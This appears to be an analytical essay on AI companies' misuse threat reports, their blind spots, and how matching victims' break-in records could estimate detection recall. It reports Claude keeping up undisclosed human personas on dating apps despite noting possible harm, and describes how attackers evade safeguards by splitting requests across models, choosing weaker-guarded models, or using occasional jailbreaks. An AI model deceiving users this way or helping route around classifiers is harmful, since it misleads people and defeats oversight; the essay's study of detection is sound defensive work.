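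| Russian purchasing of goods with military uses | Price enquiries and tender documents | Breaches of rules on use and location | Not stated | Attempts to get around European trade controls |
| Dating apps with undisclosed AI personas | Companion role-play | Not stated | Two weeks of observed activity | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |

Most of the requests in these cases could have received an accurate capability label that did not reveal the harm. In the dating apps, for example, the deception lay in telling customers that they were talking to people. Claude noted possible harm in its reasoning in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, but continued to play the persona.

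Malware can even contain a harmless prompt. Google found a program called HONESTCUE that sends Gemini a prompt requesting code, then uses that code to download and run more malware. Google considered the prompt "not malicious in its own right", so a classifier given only the prompt would have been correct to allow it.

In the chikungunya case, a capability label prompted the investigation. The label that led to the ban, which covered who the users were and how they evaded Anthropic's controls, came afterwards. Other cases had no useful label until an investigator had connected the accounts. Anthropic then uses what it learns to detect the same actor if they return. These detections may work well, but they are based on a known group's habits, not on a dangerous capability, so their success is weak evidence of how well the system would detect an unfamiliar actor.

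### What the reports leave out

Threat reports cover only the operations that a company detects and chooses to publish, so they favour careless attackers, who are easier to detect, and unusual ones. Anthropic says its cases are "examples of the most notable and novel threat activity".

Suppose that 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use a model, and that the provider catches 90 of the careless ones and 5 of the careful ones. The provider would miss more than half of the attackers, but someone who read its 95 cases might conclude that attackers usually give themselves away, because 90 of those cases would involve careless attackers. The frequent mistakes in published cases are therefore poor evidence about attackers in general.

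The reports can't show how well a signal performs either. An outside tip that exposes one operation shows that tips can work, but nobody knows how many operations drew no tip. Account links may have led investigators to hundreds of innocent customers as well. Neither Anthropic's report nor the Google and OpenAI cases described here include the number of users whom staff investigated and cleared, or the number of mistaken bans.

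Anthropic's report describes nine accounts that investigators linked to a small freelance team in Russia developing software for armed drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says it banned the accounts associated with the team, which is a defensible response to weapons development. But an innocent freelancer linked to the team by mistake would also be banned.

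The companies also make these decisions largely alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, objected that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of the findings, since it accuses competitors in the distillation cases. That is a reason to want outside checks, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

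Even if an AI company published everything it knew, its report would cover only part of attackers' AI use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different models at different stages. Some avoid AI providers entirely. ITPro reports that a Chinese-linked group attacking US medical facilities ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor its requests.

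### The missing Fable cases

Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. In the same passage, it says that safeguards greatly reduce the help those models give with harmful hacking. The safeguards are the most obvious explanation for the finding, but several others are also consistent with it.

For one thing, because of the June suspension, Fable 5 was available to the public for only about 65 of the roughly 274 days the report covers. The stolen key in the extortion case worked for three weeks and the hacktivist's campaign ran for a month, so some misuse of Fable that began in August might not have come to light by September.

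Attackers may also have preferred older models that were good enough and had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has direct evidence that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, did this. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when the safeguards degraded its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Its employees said they chose these two models because they considered their safeguards weaker.

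This is good evidence that the safeguards can deter someone. But a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use to a distiller like Zhipu, which needs an enormous number of useful answers, and could still be valuable to an intruder, who may need only a few. The UK's AI Security Institute quickly found a jailbreak for single questions, so undetected small-scale misuse is quite possible.

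Some harmful use might also fall outside Anthropic's definition of malicious activity. If a real attacker used Fable only for permitted steps and a weaker model for the rest, as in the Trajectory Labs tests, Anthropic could examine every request sent to Fable and still find no violations.

The competing explanations predict different evidence.

| Explanation | In Anthropic's records | In victims' records |
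|---|---|---|
| The safeguards block attackers | Many blocked Fable requests from accounts later tied to attacks | Signs of other models, or of none |
| Attackers avoid Fable | Few attempts of any kind | Signs of other models |
| Attackers use Fable undetected | Few flags on the relevant accounts | Keys, logs or model names that point to Fable |

Anthropic could check the middle column. It has already identified the accounts behind its published cases, so it could report how many of their users tried Fable, how often the classifiers blocked them, and whether they then moved to another model. If most had tried Fable and were repeatedly blocked, the argument for the safeguards would be much stronger.

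### Matching cases with victims' records

Only outside evidence could reveal attacks that Anthropic missed altogether. When a company suffers a break-in, its investigators often recover the attacker's tools and a timeline. If those tools contain a key for an AI service, the provider can look up the requests made with that key and check whether its classifiers flagged them at the time.

Google can already link some Gemini requests to later attacks because it investigates break-ins as well as running Gemini. In one case, a group asked Gemini to find email addresses and credentials for particular accounts, and Google soon afterwards saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts. The requests alone might have looked like aggressive sales research, but the phishing showed their purpose.

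Evidence from victims does not always identify the model. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET discovered, names the exact version of Gemini that it calls. By contrast, Google found a new exploit that criminals planned to use widely, and could say only that the model involved was probably not Gemini. The style of the code had convinced Google that the criminals used AI.

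With enough cases, matching would give an estimate of recall, which threat reports lack. Suppose outside investigators, without any help from Anthropic, find 40 break-ins in which the attacker used Claude. If Anthropic had already detected 10 of those, its recall would be about 25%. If investigators looked at 100 break-ins in which they could identify the model and none involved Fable, Fable's true share of such break-ins would probably be below 3%.

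These estimates would somewhat overstate how well Anthropic detects attackers, because an attacker careless enough to leave a key behind is probably also easier to detect. Counting cases that Anthropic learned of through tips from the same investigators would also inflate the estimates, because those are not independent detections.

The comparison could also fail if victims discover break-ins too late. After two months, Anthropic may still have the flagged requests, but under its 30-day limit it will usually have deleted the ones its classifiers missed. An outside study would therefore have to match cases quickly, or Anthropic would have to keep a minimal record of which API key used which model and when.
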